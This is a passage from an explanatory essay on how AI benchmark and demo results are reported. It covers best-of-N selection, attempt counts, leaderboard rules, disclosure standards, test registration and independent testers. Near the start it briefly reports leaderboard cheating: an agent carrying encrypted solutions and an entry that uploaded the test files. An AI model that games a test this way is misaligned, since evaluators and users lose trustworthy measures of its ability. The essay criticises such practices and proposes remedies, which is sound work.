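The requirement for equal time came after an entrant exceeded the limits. In September 2025, Terminal-Bench (2025) asked the company behind an agent called OB-1 to resubmit its result with the correct time limits. The agent came first again, so extra time hadn't been the reason for its lead. But time limits are part of a sampling budget, and readers had no way of knowing that OB-1's had been longer. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* describes worse cases, including an agent that contained encrypted solutions and an entry that uploaded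 the test files along with its software. The organisers now require a full log of every successful attempt and have an AI judge check the logs for cheating.

An entrant can still run the whole benchmark ten times, with five attempts per task each time, and submit only the best run. If the ±1.2 points is a 95% margin, this would raise the entrant's score by about 0.9 points, more than the gap between the top two entries. With one attempt per task, the gain could be up to twice as large. Requiring repeated attempts therefore reduces how much an entrant can gain by hiding its other runs, as well as measuring reliability.

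The guide also leaves some room for selection. An entrant can combine several batches of attempts in one submission, and Harbor gives "rerun failed tasks" as a reason to do so. This does little harm if "failed" means that the software crashed, but it will raise scores if it means that the agent got the task wrong. Suppose an agent has a 20% success rate on a task, and the entrant adds five more attempts whenever the first five all fail. The recorded success rate will average about 23%.

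Sayash Kapoor, Benedikt Stroebl and colleagues at Princeton and elsewhere introduced the Holistic Agent Leaderboard in 2025. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks through shared software, and the leaderboard shows the cost of each result next to its accuracy. It also shows the range of scores for agents that ran several times, but many results come from a single run. ARC Prize likewise shows cost per task next to every score on its puzzles. It allows two answers for each test grid, so even its standard score counts the better of two attempts.

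### Standards for developers' own reports

Leaderboard rules don't apply when developers publish their own results. STREAM, a reporting standard that Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025 with advice from 23 experts, is meant for this situation. It covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers who follow it publish performance statistics such as the average and the maximum, with the uncertainty and the number of runs, and describe how hard they tried to get the model to succeed. The standard is voluntary and does not cover the coding and mathematics scores that fill most launch announcements.

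The EvalEval Coalition, a group of evaluation researchers, has tackled a different obstacle, which is that results are scattered across papers, leaderboards and blog posts in incompatible formats. Its project Every Eval Ever, launched in 2026, offers a common file format for recording who ran a test, on which model and with what settings, and a shared database for the files. The common format makes missing information easier to see, but it cannot recover numbers that testers never recorded.

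Regulators have required evaluation without settling how to report it. The EU's AI Act obliges makers of the most capable general-purpose models to "perform model evaluation in accordance with standardised protocols and tools". *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) points out that the Act offers little guidance on what this should involve, leaving companies to define it. It finds the same pattern in the United States, where a voluntary framework from the standards agency NIST calls for documented test sets and metrics but doesn't say how much evaluation is enough.

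The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, adds some detail. Under its safety chapter, signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, including at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The office can ask for more. Random selection stops a company from sending only the most reassuring transcripts, but five is a small sample. If one answer in five is dangerous, five random answers will include no dangerous ones about a third of the time.

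The code sets no minimum number of runs, and the full reports go to the office, not the public. It also focuses on severe risks to society, so a company can follow it fully and still launch a product with a video chosen from 500 takes.

### How much gets disclosed

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found two reports that gave the same model SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart, and after an afternoon reading both, they still couldn't tell which to cite. They then scored 12 well-known benchmark papers in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* on five kinds of information: the exact benchmark, the software around the model, the model's settings, the cost, and the reasons for failures. Each kind got 0 if absent, 0.5 if partial and 1 if complete.

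The eight papers on agents averaged 0.38, and the four papers on older, simpler tests averaged 0.66. None of the eight agent papers gave the cost of running the models. Only two of the 12 papers fully disclosed the model's settings, which include the number of attempts and how the researchers combined them. The other ten may still have stated the number of attempts. The original SWE-bench paper, for example, says each model produced one solution per task, but it got half marks because it omitted other settings, such as the test date.

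The audit covers 12 papers that introduced benchmarks, rather than announcements of winning scores, and one person scored all the papers. It shows that even careful researchers leave out a lot, but it doesn't show how often companies do.

Bjarnason and colleagues make a broader but less exact complaint, that too few papers on agents state the number of runs. No audit seems to have counted how many system cards, the reports that companies release with new models, state that number.

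Leaderboard records are just as patchy. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, examined 134 entries on SWE-bench Verified and found that only 61 had a single usable label for the model. Some entries gave a web address instead of a model's name, and others wrote the same model's name in two different ways. These problems matter because the software around a model strongly affects its score. Scores for agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet spanned 29.8 points, while those of the top 30 entries spanned only 8.8.

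Some teams submitted the same agent with the same model more than once. Liu and colleagues found five such cases, with a median gap of 5.4 points between the highest and lowest scores. That gap could be mostly luck, since Bjarnason's team saw identical runs differ by up to six points. One agent, though, solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks in three submissions. A gap of 23 points is far too large for luck, so somebody must have changed the system, but there is no record of what changed.

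Martinez and Franch (2025), in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, had to search blogs, papers and LinkedIn posts to work out how 178 entries were produced, because the leaderboards didn't require submitters to explain their methods. Mislabelled numbers can also spread by accident. Aider published a chart comparing its result with a rival's pass@3 because the rival's website hadn't labelled the figure clearly, and corrected the chart eight days later.

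### Good and poor examples

A single announcement can contain both good and poor disclosure. When Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported a score of 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over ten runs on all 500 tasks. It also reported a "high compute" score of 82.0%, obtained by the same kind of selection as Claude 4's, but described the number of attempts only as "multiple". Readers therefore couldn't estimate how much sampling the 82.0% score required.

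A published number of attempts can mislead readers who overlook how the developer turned the attempts into a score. According to OpenAI's December 2024 system card for o1, the model had five tries at each SWE-bench Verified task, and OpenAI averaged only the tries that produced a non-empty answer. If two of the five tries are correct, one is wrong and two are empty, the task counts as 67% solved, although only 40% of the tries succeeded. OpenAI disclosed this rule but still labelled the result pass@1, and a newspaper chart would have no room for the explanation.

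The number of attempts can greatly affect a model's score. When Google DeepMind recalculated its model's score on a test of AI research skills to allow several attempts instead of one, the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72. Both figures are accurate, but the single-attempt score alone would have misled readers into thinking the model much less capable, because a person who uses AI for research can usually try again.

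Outside researchers often report more fully. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) gives each model's average over five runs with a 95% confidence interval, the share of software tasks solved at least once in two attempts, and the published score for comparison, all in one table. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) is a good example of how to describe a picker. The researchers had a small model produce eight solutions to each SWE-bench Verified task and tested different pickers on the same saved solutions. The pickers never saw the hidden test results, which the researchers used only for the final score and to calculate how well a perfect picker would have done.

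### What a full disclosure contains

Suppose a start-up launches a video generator with a film made of 12 short clips. The company and its figures are invented. Next to the film, it publishes this:

| Item | The company's disclosure |
|---|---|
| Attempts per prompt | 40 clips, each eight seconds long |
| Prompts tried | 60, of which 12 appear in the film |
| Model versions tried | Three; all the counted clips come from the version on sale |
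| Picker | Two employees chose the best clip for each prompt, and the marketing director chose the 12 prompts |
| Stopping rule | Always 40 clips, however good or bad the first ones were |
| Successes | 312 of 2,400 clips did what the prompt asked, and 192 of these came from the 12 prompts in the film |
| Edits | Staff trimmed the clips to about four seconds, adjusted the colour and added music, but changed nothing else in the picture |
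| Human help | Staff spent a week rewording the prompts, which took another 600 clips |
| Cost | $0.50 per clip at the customer's price, or $1,500 in all |
| Unpicked outputs | 100 clips drawn at random from the 2,400, posted without edits |

The film alone shows 12 good clips out of 12. A reader can work out from the table that the success rate was 13% overall, 40% on the 12 prompts in the film and about 6% on the 48 that the company left out. Even the 40% is probably a little high, because the director may have preferred prompts that happened to go well.

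A customer who generates four clips would have an 87% chance of at least one success with a typical prompt from the film and about a 23% chance with a typical one of the others. Across all 60 prompts, the chance is about 36% at most. Calculating it from the overall 13% success rate would give 43%, which is too high because the prompts differ so much. Each successful clip costs about $1.25 with the film's prompts and $8 with the others. Customers who don't spend a week perfecting their prompts may do worse than either group.

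Viewers would have learned very little of this from the label "best of 40". A prompt with a 6% success rate has about a 92% chance of at least one success in 40 attempts, so the company could probably have made a film of good clips from the prompts it dropped.

The random clips let readers check what the company counts as a success. About 13 of the 100 should be successes, though anywhere from 7 to 20 would be unremarkable. If a reader counts only four, the company has judged its clips more generously than that reader would. Posting the clips takes almost no effort, and it protects customers whose standard of success differs from the company's, even when the company is entirely honest.

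A report of a benchmark score should include nearly the same details, with tasks in place of prompts. It should also give the number of tasks, any tasks left out, and whether the picker had access to the answers.

### When attempts are hard to count

People who work with an AI over a long conversation may object that they have no meaningful number of attempts to report. When a mathematician spends three weeks discussing a problem with a model, she suggests an approach, the model finds a mistake, she rephrases the question, and part of the answer is her own, so the work isn't a series of separate attempts. The Google team that built up its prompts for Parti by trial and error was in a similar position.

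The objection is right that the formulas require separate attempts. But the mathematician can still report how many conversations she began, how many hours and tokens they took, and which other problems she gave up on. The maker of the short film *Catacombs* also worked by trial and error, and could still report the number of generations and hours. The mathematician can also publish the conversation so that other mathematicians can judge how much of the insight was hers.

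Another partial remedy is to rerun the final prompt in 20 fresh sessions. If 15 of them produce a valid proof, anyone with that prompt can expect similar results. That success rate doesn't measure how often three weeks of work produce such a prompt, and the prompt may already contain most of the answer.

### When repeated runs are expensive

Cost may justify not repeating a test, but it is a weaker reason for not disclosing how many times the test was run. Developers already have that number in their records, and writing "one run" next to a score costs nothing. Moghadasi and Ghaderi make a similar point about researchers who test on only part of a benchmark to save money. They consider that a rational choice and object only to hiding it.

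The cost of repeated runs also varies widely. The Terminal-Bench entries mentioned earlier cost from $134 to $2,059 each, presumably for all five attempts per task. A company that spends millions on a model can easily afford this, but university researchers may not be able to. The 21,730 runs for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $40,000, so running each one five times would have cost about $200,000. Bjarnason's team used 25.6 billion tokens for 60,000 coding runs, or an average of about 213 million for each pass through the 500 tasks.

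Researchers with a small budget sometimes do better to test more tasks than to repeat runs. Suppose tasks have success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and a tester wants to estimate the average over all tasks of that kind. With 500 tasks and one attempt at each, the standard error is about 2.2 points. Five attempts at each task reduce it to about 1.5, but one attempt at each of 2,500 different tasks would reduce it to 1.0. Repeated attempts are useful when the tester needs to know how reliable a system is, or when there are no more tasks. Otherwise, a tester can use a single run, report that, and avoid claiming a lead of one or two points.

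### When the budget is a trade secret

Companies may not want rivals to know how many versions of a model they trained or how much computing they used to produce an answer. Martinez and Franch suggest that SWE-bench benefited from not requiring these details. Most of its entries came from companies, which could show what their products did without revealing how they worked. Requiring disclosure might have led to fewer entries and a less useful leaderboard.

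This is a good argument for keeping the method secret. But the number of attempts usually reveals little about the method, though it does reveal something about cost. Companies also tend to disclose the number more readily when it flatters them, as Coca-Cola did with its 70,000 clips.

Developers can often disclose a range instead of the exact number of attempts, because the benefit of extra attempts grows slowly. For example, a developer might test several versions of a system on 500 tasks, where every version has a true success rate of 70%. If it discloses only that it tested between 10 and 30 versions, readers can still work out that luck inflated the best version's score by 3.2 to 4.2 points on average.

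Giving a range for the number of attempts works less well when a system either completes a task or doesn't. A system that succeeds somewhere in 10 to 1,000 attempts could have a success rate as low as 0.5% if there were 10 attempts, or about 0.005% if there were 1,000. For such tasks, the presenter needs to give a narrow range or publish the success rate instead.

ARC Prize at first did not publish the cost of running OpenAI's o3 preview at its expensive setting. It did report that this setting used about 172 times as much computing as the cheaper one, whose cost it had published, so readers could get a good estimate of the missing cost by multiplying the two figures.

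### Limits, registered tests and outside testers

Some organisers limit the budget instead of relying on disclosure. ARC Prize's main leaderboard has shown only systems that cost less than $10,000 to test. By ARC Prize's revised estimates, testing the o3 preview on the 100 puzzles cost about $2,600 at the lower setting, which would have qualified, and about $456,000 at the higher one, which would not. A limit like this makes results easier to compare, but it allows more attempts every year as computing gets cheaper, and it doesn't cover the versions a developer tried before the official test.

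A quota on submissions deals with that second problem. SWE-bench grades submissions to its Multimodal benchmark, which includes images, on its own servers and limits how often a team can submit. SWE-bench's *Submit to Multimodal Leaderboard* says that quotas reload every 30 days. A team can't use scores to pick the best of 50 versions if it can't see them. Teams can ask by email for a larger quota, so the protection depends on how readily the organisers agree and whether they publish each team's number of submissions.

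Developers can also register a test in advance by publishing the tasks, the number of attempts, the picker and the rule for success, or by depositing them with someone trustworthy if the tasks must stay secret. FrontierMath Erdős did part of this by fixing its 68 conjectures before any model tried them, so GPT-6 Astra's two solutions can be read as a success rate.

The best evidence that registration matters comes from medicine. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large trials of heart treatments and preventive measures funded by the US government. Researchers began publicly registering such trials and their main outcomes in 2000. Of the 30 trials published before then, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published afterwards. Other things also changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop. But a drop is what we would expect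 if researchers had previously been free to choose which outcome to emphasise.

Registration is harder in AI, because a developer may replace a model within weeks and can run a test privately in an afternoon before registering it. A company could also register 20 tests and advertise one. Readers would notice only if the register were public and somebody checked it.

When outside testers run an evaluation, developers can't choose which runs to report. SWE-rebench, which tests coding agents on recent software bugs, was set up partly because teams that graded themselves could report pass@N as pass@1, and because scores vary so much between runs. Its maintainers run all the models themselves with the same software. Epoch AI similarly reran GPQA to check the scores reported by eight developers, and found only small differences.

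An outside tester can measure only the model it receives. It can't tell how many versions the developer discarded, and the model may not be the one that goes on sale, as happened with o3. But once a product is public, anybody can repeat the demonstration. For the invented video generator, a customer could make 20 new clips for each of the 12 prompts in the film for $120. The clips would give a fair estimate of the success rate on those prompts, even if the company had disclosed only their wording.
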